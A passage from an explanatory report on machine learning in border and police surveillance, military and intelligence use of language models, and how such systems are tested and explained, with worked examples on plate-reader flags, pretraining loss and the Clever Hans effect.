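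The type of learning the algorithm uses is not established, though the word "abnormal" suggests anomaly detection. AP could not determine how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. Agents have also set their own criteria and stopped people for driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car or making short trips to the border region. In a budget request for 2024, CBP described a system that helps identify patterns indicative of illegal activity by matching plates against "established hot lists", a process that involves no learning about travel.

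Several different programs would fit this description. The program could be a written rule, such as "reached the border region and turned back within a day", a score of how far each journey is from common journeys, or a supervised model trained on past seizures. An overseer could judge the rule by reading it. For the anomaly score, the overseer would need to know which journeys the system treats as normal and to see a sample of what it flags. For the supervised model, the overseer would first ask for a test on cases held back from training and an account of how officers came to make the seizures it was trained on. The type of program may also change, as CBP was set to receive more than $2.7 billion to build out its border surveillance systems, in part by adding AI, according to AP.

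CBP told AP that it uses the readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and the Constitution. It declined to describe specific uses, citing national security.

### Two drivers

Alek Schott lives in Houston and works for a company that sells products to pipeline firms. In March 2022 he drove to Carrizo Springs in south Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, met a female colleague in the morning and went with her to a business meeting. According to AP, federal agents knew all of this. At the Border Patrol's request, sheriff's deputies from Bexar County stopped him on his way home, held him for more than an hour and searched his truck, but found nothing.

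The trip was ordinary for Schott. The Institute for Justice's *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*, the case page of the law firm that represents him, explains that he regularly drives to south Texas for work because one of the world's largest oil fields is there. A night near the border may be rare among all the cars in Houston, but it is probably routine among people who sell equipment to oil companies. A density-based score can compare a driver with the right neighbours only if the data identify them, and a licence plate does not show the driver's trade.

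Accounts differ on what first drew attention to Schott. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) reports that AI-powered plate readers flagged an abnormal driving pattern. *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff's Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026) reports that an unidentified person sent the tip because of Schott's route, his direction and a woman he had dropped off at a hotel. Joel Babb, the deputy who made the stop, knew this person only as "Kiki" and believed he worked at a federal intelligence centre in Laredo. Both accounts could be true if an algorithm flagged Schott and an analyst added details. But plate records alone would hardly show who was in the truck, so the case is weak evidence about what the algorithm does by itself.

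The other driver, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, was taking parcels from immigrant communities in South Carolina to the border city of Brownsville in February 2025 when a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him for driving at 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. According to police and court records that AP obtained, the Border Patrol had asked for the stop and suggested that the vehicle might contain contraband. Gutierrez Lugo consented to a search, which found no contraband. The officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor explained that customers had paid in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money and the vehicle, but the company's owner estimated his legal fees at $20,000.

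### Hidden reasons and unreliable labels

Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because the stated reason conceals the federal tip that prompted them. Former officials told AP that the Border Patrol tried to keep the programme out of court documents and police reports, and proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing its details. Babb testified that he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which acknowledges a tip without revealing its source. He received tips through a WhatsApp group shared with federal agents and deleted the chat from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered part of it.

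This secrecy makes it hard for a driver to challenge a stop. It also damages the evidence needed to evaluate the system. If a report attributes a stop to a drifting car and records that officers found nothing, a later reader cannot tell that the system wrongly flagged the driver. In Schott's case, the record may also have been false. According to an account of the trial quoted by Charles, deputies later reported finding traces of drugs, but footage from their body cameras showed no such evidence. An analyst who used those reports as labels would have counted the stop of an innocent man as a success, and a model trained on them would have learned to flag similar drivers.

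Arrests are not much better as labels. Gutierrez Lugo's stop led to an arrest, so it would count as a success, even though nobody ever charged him.

### How often the flags are right

The figures on the programme's success come from recollection. One former agent, who worked on pattern detection in California, told AP that it had an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned to identify suspicious patterns. A former official from another sector knew of no successful interdictions based only on plate patterns.

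These accounts need not contradict each other. Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 on the monitored roads carries contraband, and the system flags half of those vehicles. For 85% of all flags to be right, it could flag only about one innocent vehicle in 113,000, which is roughly a ninth of the lowest false alarm rate in the NSA's SKYNET slides. Travel patterns alone seem unlikely to achieve this. An agent who reviewed many flags, checked them against other intelligence and asked for stops only in the strongest cases might reach 85%, but the figure would then reflect the agent's selection more than the algorithm's accuracy. Without the number of stops or a definition of success, it is impossible to check whether this happened.

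After searching Schott's truck, Babb remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers take this to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing. Read literally, it would imply a precision of 10%, but Babb was speaking at the roadside about searches in general, including any that did not begin with a plate reader. For comparison, the Institute for Justice cites state data showing that police across Texas searched vehicles in 379,680 stops in 2022 and found contraband less than half the time. Police made those searches on many grounds, so the data cannot be used to judge whether plate patterns help.

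A proper comparison would also include unflagged vehicles. Customs officers at a border crossing may search cars without suspicion, so they could search a random sample and see whether flagged cars carry contraband more often. Highway police do not have this power, and people who cross a bridge from Mexico are a poor sample of drivers on an interstate near San Antonio.

### The verdict and the questions from Congress

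Schott complained to the sheriff's office, which told him to file a lawsuit if he did not like how it worked. He sued in 2023. On 28 September 2026, a federal jury found Bexar County liable for violating his constitutional rights. According to Charles, the jurors deliberated for three hours and awarded him $76. This was apparently one dollar for each minute of the stop, which lasted 76 minutes according to the title of Fox (2026), *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause*.

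Schott's supporters read the verdict broadly. Fox, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it an indictment of the modern surveillance dragnet, and the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) presents it as the end of the county's scheme. But what the jury had to decide was narrower. As Putman (2026) reports in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, the verdict centred on evidence that Schott had not committed the stated traffic violation and that a county policy or custom had caused the stop. His own dashcam showed that he had not drifted out of his lane. The case was against the county and its officers, and the jury did not have to decide whether the Border Patrol's algorithm works or whether its use is lawful. Had Schott really crossed the line at the edge of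 the road, the same tip might have led to a stop that was much harder to challenge. (In a separate case, a federal judge found a warrantless search of a month of vehicle records unconstitutional, according to WBAP's *Federal Judge Rules Warrantless Flock Search Violated Fourth Amendment* (2026).)

Within days of AP's investigation, Senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to the head of CBP, calling on the agency to stop using plate readers and predictive algorithms immediately. He asked CBP to say by 15 December 2025 whether it had tested the accuracy of its algorithms before deployment, whether it was still testing them, how many people it had flagged, and how often flags had led to stops or arrests. He also asked whether CBP tracks flags that later prove incorrect or unjustified.

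A letter from one senator cannot compel CBP to reply, but with full answers an outsider could estimate the system's precision for the first time, provided that CBP counted Gutierrez Lugo among the mistakes. The senator does not directly ask how many smugglers the system misses, though a good accuracy test would include an estimate. The only request that might reveal how the algorithm defines suspicious behaviour is a general one for a description of the technology.

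### Flock Safety's pattern alerts

Private companies also sell tools that search for patterns in plate records. Flock Safety operates more than 120,000 plate readers in the United States, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026). In February 2025 the company announced Multi-State Insights, a feature that alerts police when "suspect vehicles" appear in several states. Flock said that trafficking and organised retail crime often cross state lines, and that the alerts would help investigators uncover criminal networks. Other Flock tools find vehicles that cameras often record together, or that appear in several chosen locations.

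In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, written for the ACLU, Stanley (2025) objects that such tools generate suspicion, whereas police previously used the cameras to learn more about vehicles they already suspected. He points out that the public does not know what logic the algorithms follow, what data the company trained them on or how often they make mistakes. If the training data include past criminal records, he adds, a driver might look suspicious merely for living in a heavily policed neighbourhood. He also asks whether any movement pattern fits criminals without also fitting far more innocent people.

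That last question, about the base rate, applies whatever the algorithm is. Suppose two neighbours leave for work at the same time and pass the same camera together on 20 mornings a month, while two smugglers drive in convoy twice a month. A tool that ranks pairs by how often cameras record them together will put the neighbours first. An analyst could discount pairs with the same daily commute, but that would make smugglers who live and work near each other harder to find.

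Stanley's argument about what the alerts do is less certain. In the announcement, "suspect vehicles" could mean cars that police have already listed or cars that the software has singled out. In the first case, Multi-State Insights only extends an existing suspicion across state lines. The tools for finding convoys may use simple counts rather than a learned model. As with the Border Patrol, outsiders cannot tell whether the system uses unsupervised learning, supervised learning or an ordinary database query.

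AP found that for a time the Border Patrol had access to at least 1,600 Flock licence plate readers in 22 states. In 2025, a spokesperson said Flock had paused its pilot programmes with CBP and another federal agency "for now".

In August 2026, after heavy public criticism, Flock announced several changes:

- It cut its standard storage period from a month to a week, adding that about 90% of searches already fall within a week of the recording. Agencies can still choose longer periods, and a new "Evidence Mode" preserves data when a search has a case number.
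- Police forces can decide for which kinds of offence other forces may search their data.
- Every search now requires a case code.
- All customers receive a tool called Audit Assistance, which flags abnormal searches by police officers.

None of these changes directly restricts the pattern alerts, but the shorter storage period might affect them if they rely on stored records. With only a week of data, the software could not track a vehicle's habits over months, which protects privacy. It also could not learn that a driver like Schott regularly makes the same long trip, so a routine journey might look more unusual than it is.

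The ACLU considers the shorter period a possible improvement, but warns that Evidence Mode could preserve large amounts of data about people who are not under suspicion. It doubts that the required codes will prevent misuse, because officers had passed an earlier check by typing "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason for a search.

Flock's evidence that Audit Assistance works is that its customers identified more misuse after they began using it. The ACLU replies that, without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. The same objection applies to anomaly detection in general, although here the people under scrutiny are police officers. The ACLU calls for an independent evaluation. An evaluator could start as the DARPA project did, by planting some improper searches and counting how many the tool flags.

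## Self-supervised pretraining: general models whose abilities are found after training

An anomaly detector does only one job, but a large language model can translate an intercepted call, draft an arrest report or write a computer program. Its developers first train it only to predict the next word of a text, and they discover much of what it can do by trying it out.

### Next-word prediction and its loss

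Developers split each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a probability. If a customs report contains the sentence "The driver opened the boot", a model that has received the first four words might give "door" a probability of 50% and "boot" 20%. The right answer is the next word in the report, "boot", so nobody has to label it.

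Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results over all n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token t, given all earlier tokens), summed over t = 1 to n

If a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 20% and 80% to three successive correct tokens, its loss is (0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.84. A model that assigned 43% to every correct token would have the same loss, and one that was always certain and correct would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Training lowers it in many small steps, as in supervised learning.

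Lowering the loss takes more than learning grammar. In the sentence "The lorry left at nine and drove for four hours, so it arrived at one", a model that can add will give "one" a higher probability than a model that can't. The training text also contains translations, computer programs with descriptions of what they do, and exam questions followed by answers. Learning to add or translate therefore lowers the loss, even though nobody set either as a task.

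OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from this "simpler and less interpretable process". Users can often obtain a new ability simply by describing a task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that such tasks were not explicitly part of pretraining, and that researchers probably don't know the full range of them. A truck recogniser has a fixed list of outputs, and an analyst can look through the groups a clustering program returns, but a language model can output any text, so an overseer has no complete list to inspect.

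### What later training adds

Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it sample requests with good answers, and it learns to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that at Anthropic this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless.

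OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

However, both stages define good behaviour through a limited number of cases. A model trained to refuse 5,000 different requests to track a private person will probably refuse similar requests, but those examples don't determine what it does when a user splits the job into ten harmless-looking steps. The scores can also be a proxy for what developers want, as arrests were for theft. If the people who score summaries of phone calls prefer confident summaries, training will favour confidence whether or not the calls support it. Flaws from pretraining can survive too, as they do in pretrained image models.

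Whether training helps or harms a model can even depend on the model's size and design. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only models with around 100 billion. Other researchers soon achieved the same improvement in smaller models of a different design.

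An overseer therefore can't assume that a new version of an assistant has the old version's abilities, even if the supplier kept the same pretrained model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 models whose parameters anyone can download and estimated how much capability rose over time among models with equal pretraining loss. It rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year on an index that combines many tests, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models improved. A rise of that size is hard to dismiss, though the estimate is rough because Ivanov compared existing models instead of retraining one model in several ways.

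### Forecasting the average loss

Developers can forecast the pretraining loss fairly well from the size of the model and the amount of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual formula, for a model with p parameters and d tokens of training data:

loss = floor + a / p^b + c / d^e

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate the floor and the constants a, b, c and e from small models, then calculate a large model's loss before training it. If b were 0.3, for example, each doubling of the parameters would shrink the second term by 19%.

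This works only if researchers train the small models carefully. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With only four combinations of training settings for each size, they found no regular pattern. They needed 256 combinations for an accurate fit, and they warn that small errors still compound during extrapolation.

The formula also doesn't include time, so a forecast for next year requires a guess about what companies will build and which methods they will invent. OpenAI's record shows how wrong such a guess can be. The company measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and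 by about 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second.

The reasons for the acceleration are disputed. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration is partly catching up and may not last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits gw's explanation. It also reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, because the set of test code was small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Under either explanation,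 extending the 2022–2025 line would have given a badly wrong prediction for 2026.

The next table shows OpenAI's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each loss into the probability a model would have to give every correct token to get that loss.

| Loss | Equivalent probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
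|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | "Further transformative capabilities", expected |

A rise from 40% to 47% does not suggest new mathematics. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is hard to verify, but an expectation of "further transformative capabilities" gives a tester nothing specific to test for. Pachocki concedes some of this. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki's post lists four weaknesses of the measure: companies' figures are hard to compare, the loss is far removed from tests that anyone could act on, it leaves out progress after pretraining,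 and its lower limit is unknown.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues had made the gap between loss and abilities famous in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training task might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of design.

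A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, and the digits are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability q^L. They acknowledge that the digits are not really independent. The table shows what happens as q rises.

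| Chance that one digit is right | Average wrong digits out of five | All five right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but a researcher who counts only perfect ten-digit answers sees almost none and then a sudden jump. With 50 test questions, a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually be measured as zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for GPT-3, even the smallest models scored above chance in arithmetic. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

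Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers fell even in small models whose scores had not yet risen, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later reported that, on two large sets of exam questions, performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value, even on continuous measures such as the probability given to the right answer.

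Schaeffer and colleagues made a good case that many of the jumps are less mysterious than they looked. But an artillery officer who needs a ten-digit grid reference can't use one with only nine correct digits, so the all-or-nothing score is what matters to the officer. Their argument helps predict such a jump only if someone thought of the task beforehand and measured the model's chance of getting each digit right.

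### Predicting scores on known tests

Researchers still disagree about how well they can forecast performance on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Measuring loss on web text rather than computer code changed which of two training datasets looked better for one question-answering test.

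Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reached a more hopeful result in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They predicted accuracy directly from the amount of computation used in training, without using the loss. For models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the models used to fit the forecasts, the predictions on 12 well-known tests were wrong by an average of two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, using a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far.

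These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the mix of training data and the ratio of text to parameters fixed, while Lourie, Hu and Cho showed that such details can change the trend. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their formula only to models that already scored at least five points above chance, so their method can predict how fast an existing ability will grow but not when a new one will appear.

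All this work also concerns existing tests. A forecast that a model will answer 90% of questions correctly doesn't identify the 10% it will get wrong, and for an intelligence agency those could be the questions in one dialect.

### Language models in intelligence and war

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been training a language model on intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages. A former intelligence technologist had described the project at a public conference, but only anonymous former officials described its intended use. They told the reporters that officers would be able to ask the model questions about people under surveillance. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the agency had started using it.

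Such a model learns what people in these conversations usually say, and it may fill a gap in a poor recording with something plausible that nobody said. Linguists could test for this by checking 1,000 summaries against the recordings. If they found no invented meetings, the rule of three would put the true rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 300 invented meetings across 100,000 calls. The test would also cover only summaries, so it would not show how reliably the model answers other questions an officer could ask, such as which of two cousins sounds more hostile.

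Microsoft confirmed in May 2025 that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers do on their own servers.

The US defence department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and that December it opened a platform that gives its staff access to Google's Gemini. There is less evidence about how such models are used in combat. In March 2026 the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data in the war with Iran, and said that people made the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name the tools. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that they included Anthropic's model Claude,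 working within the Maven system, and that the two together suggested and ranked targets. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported, also citing unnamed sources, that the military used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The model's role in that operation has not been publicly established.

### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's contract excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the defence department wanted to use the company's model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. The department replied that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

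The talks failed in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. OpenAI accepted the wording about lawful purposes, but said that its own agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

The disagreement was over who sets the limits, but general-purpose models make any limit hard to apply. A company that sells a truck recogniser knows roughly what its customer will do with it. A language model's customer may use the same model and similar prompts to summarise one intercepted message or to profile a whole town, so a ban on profiling has little effect unless somebody can examine how the customer uses the system.

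### Police reports and intelligence files

Axon, which makes body cameras, sells American police forces Draft One, which uses a language model to draft reports from the cameras' audio. The officer edits and signs the draft. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the product did not keep the original draft, so a defence lawyer could not later tell the model's words from the officer's. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring police to disclose the use of AI in reports and to keep the first draft.

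Some errors are easy to catch. Police in Heber City, Utah, who were testing such software, told a local television station that one draft described an officer turning into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

A plausible error caused far more trouble in Britain. In 2025 West Midlands Police supported banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match in Birmingham, and its intelligence report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told members of Parliament that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying it came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The false match looked like any other entry in the report, though checking a fixture list would have exposed it in minutes.

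## Testing and explaining a model that has no correct answers to compare with

Officers could have caught the invented football match by checking a list of real matches. No such list exists for the groups a clustering program returns or for an anomaly score, so testers rely on partial substitutes. They can measure how distinct the groups are, rerun the program on slightly different data, investigate a small sample of cases, and watch for changes once the system is in use.

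### Scoring the groups themselves

The statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced a widely used measure of distinctness, the silhouette, in 1987. For each case, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The silhouette runs from −1 to 1. A high value means the case is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative value means another group is closer on average. Unlike the total spread in k-means, the average silhouette can get worse when an analyst adds groups, so analysts use it to choose the number of groups. For the eight border drivers, with stays measured in hours, two groups have an average silhouette of 0.81. Putting H alone in a third group lowers the average to 0.70, if the silhouette of a case alone in its group is set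 to zero.

The measure cannot settle which of the two groups H belongs to.

| Stays recorded in | Groups that k-means returns | Average silhouette | H's silhouette | H's silhouette in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | H with E, F and G | 0.81 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| Days | H with A, B, C and D | 0.79 | 0.37 | −0.37 |

Each grouping scores well because the silhouette uses the same distances that produced the grouping. An analyst who had measured stays only in hours would have no reason to doubt the first row.

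Resampling tests whether a grouping depends on which records happen to be in the file. The analyst reruns the program on many random subsets and counts how often the same drivers end up together. With only eight drivers, leaving out one at a time is enough. The other seven keep their groups in every run, whether time is measured in hours or days. Both groupings are stable, yet they place driver H differently. Resampling can expose a grouping that rests on a few odd records, but it can't test the analyst's choice of features, units and method, because every rerun repeats those choices.

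Both checks can also give good results when the data contain no groups. Suppose an analyst groups thousands of drivers by length of stay alone, and the stays are spread evenly between 0 and 48 hours. If the analyst asks for two groups, k-means splits the drivers at about 24 hours, and does the same on almost any large subset. The average silhouette is about 0.63, and by a common rule of thumb anything above 0.5 suggests reasonable structure. One safeguard is to run the program on artificial records without groups and see whether the real records score clearly higher.

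### Small labelled samples and monitoring

Investigating even a few cases can provide information that no internal score can. Suppose a program returns a group of 2,000 drivers, and officers investigate 100 of them at random. If seven are couriers, the group's precision is about 7%, and the true figure plausibly lies between 3% and 14%. This is enough to show that "couriers" is the wrong name for the group. To find out how many couriers the program put in other groups, officers would have to sample those groups too.

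The sample has to be random. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* that testing an anomaly detector on known outliers, though easier, can strongly over- or underestimate its performance, because it is hard to come up with a set that represents every kind of anomaly. For example, a detector that finds stolen cars may still miss cars with copied number plates.

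Once the system is running, its operators can track quantities that need no labels, such as the share of drivers it flags, the size of each group and the average distance from new drivers to the nearest group centre. If that distance doubles, the new drivers are unlike those the model was built on. But if the share of flagged drivers doubles, operators can't tell from that figure alone whether the cause is a festival or a new smuggling route. And if smugglers start to copy commuters' habits, the system may miss more of them without any change in these figures.

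### Text on the X-rays

A model can pass all these checks and still rely on something irrelevant. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's unintended gestures. They had mostly studied it in supervised learning before *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined it in models trained without task labels. The figures below come from the preprint of that paper. It was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin.

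One experiment simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had few X-rays of infected patients. The researchers combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 from a newer collection on the website GitHub, of which 342 showed the disease. They used a pretrained model, PubMedCLIP, to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers. PubMedCLIP is based on CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with their captions, and was trained further on medical images and captions. The researchers then used labels to train a classifier on these numbers.

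The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of healthy cases that a test correctly clears. Results for the two sources differed greatly, which the combined figure does not show.

| Source of test images | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0 | 45 | 0% |
| GitHub | 70 | 25 | 40% |
| Both | 70 | 70 | 14% |

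On the GitHub images alone, balanced accuracy was 75.2%. A false positive rate of 40% on 25 images means about ten mistakes, so the true rate could be roughly 20% to 60%. Even 20% would be bad for a diagnostic tool. The GitHub images came from many sources and were also more like the variety a hospital would see.

The researchers examined why PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar and found that much of the similarity came from text printed on the images. They conclude that this explains the false positives, because relying on text makes it hard to tell sick patients from healthy ones within the GitHub collection.

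That is plausible, but the classifier could also have learned another shortcut from its training data. All 272 COVID-19 examples came from GitHub, compared with only 168 of the 2,720 healthy ones, so a classifier could have done quite well just by recognising the GitHub collection, whatever PubMedCLIP had learned. The text is good evidence of a flaw in the pretrained model, but some of the 40% may come from how the researchers combined the two collections to imitate what hurried developers might do.

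### Tracing a score back to its inputs

The researchers found the text with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from a model's output score and works backwards through the network's layers. At each layer, it divides the score among the units in proportion to their contributions, until it has divided the whole score among the pixels.

For a simple anomaly score, the calculation fits on a few lines. Take the squared distance from driver H to the nearest other driver. With stays in hours, that driver is G:

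(4 − 8)² + (14 − 4)² = 16 + 100 = 116

The difference in stay accounts for 100 of the 116 points, or 86%. If stays are measured in days, the nearest driver is D and the sum becomes 4 + 0.84 = 4.84, of which the difference in trips accounts for 4, or 83%. Both explanations are correct, because each describes how one version of the model reached its score. But an officer who read "unusual mainly because of length of stay" as a fact about H would be misled, because the main reason depends on the unit used to measure stays.

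Explaining the similarity between two images takes one more step, because it depends on both of them. A pretrained model represents each image as a list of numbers, and the similarity is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. An extension called BiLRP traces each number back to the pixels of its own image, then multiplies the two sets of contributions.

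Suppose one of these numbers is 6 for the first X-ray, with 5 coming from a printed caption and 1 from the lungs. For the second X-ray it is 4, with 3 from the caption and 1 from the lungs. Their product adds 24 to the similarity, which divides as follows:

| | Caption of second X-ray | Lungs of second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Caption of first X-ray | 15 | 5 |
| Lungs of first X-ray | 3 | 1 |

The two captions together account for 15 of the 24 points, and the two sets of lungs for 1. Two real images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, with one pixel from each image, so the researchers added up the pairs' scores over larger patches and drew lines between the patches that mattered most.

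The method needs neither diagnoses nor a record of which collection an image came from, so an overseer could use it before anyone has chosen a task for the model. But a person still has to look at the lines and recognise that a caption is irrelevant to a lung disease. That is easy with X-rays, but if the model rated two phone users as similar mostly because of calls after midnight, few people could say whether this was a shortcut or a real sign of a courier.

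### Trucks, fish and a check on the explanations

The researchers then tested on three general image models whether the explanations predicted real failures. They trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. BiLRP indicated that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. In pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people holding or standing near the fish, and hardly to the fish themselves.

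The researchers then added a logo to every truck picture, so that the logo no longer helped to tell the classes apart. For fish, they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table shows accuracy before and after each change.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
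| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised model | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result fits the explanations closely. CLIP was the only model that had relied on the logo, and the only one whose accuracy fell by more than a percentage point. The fish result is less clear. The supervised model also lost two points, so the pictures with people may have been harder. CLIP lost only slightly more, at 2.7 points, but Barlow Twins lost 7.5.

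Kauffmann and colleagues trace these behaviours to the pretraining tasks. CLIP learns to match pictures to captions, and printed words and faces are useful clues for this. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two altered crops of the same picture. A person in the middle appears in most crops, so recognising the person is enough. The designers never programmed any of these models to ignore fish, and a larger collection of similar pictures would probably not have changed what the task rewarded.

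A flaw in a pretrained model has wider consequences than one in a single supervised model, because many developers build on the same pretrained model. BIFOLD describes such models as a single point of failure and notes that PubMedCLIP inherited its attention to text from CLIP. A military recogniser built on CLIP could have the same problem, since drone video often includes on-screen coordinates and other text.

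### A factory detector and better pictures

The second main experiment was on anomaly detection in factories. The researchers used a public collection of product photographs. The training photographs show only products without defects, while the test photographs include defective ones. The detector scored each photograph by its distance from the training photographs, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It did well on five of the 15 kinds of product, including bottles, pills and toothbrushes, and the researchers examined it on those five.

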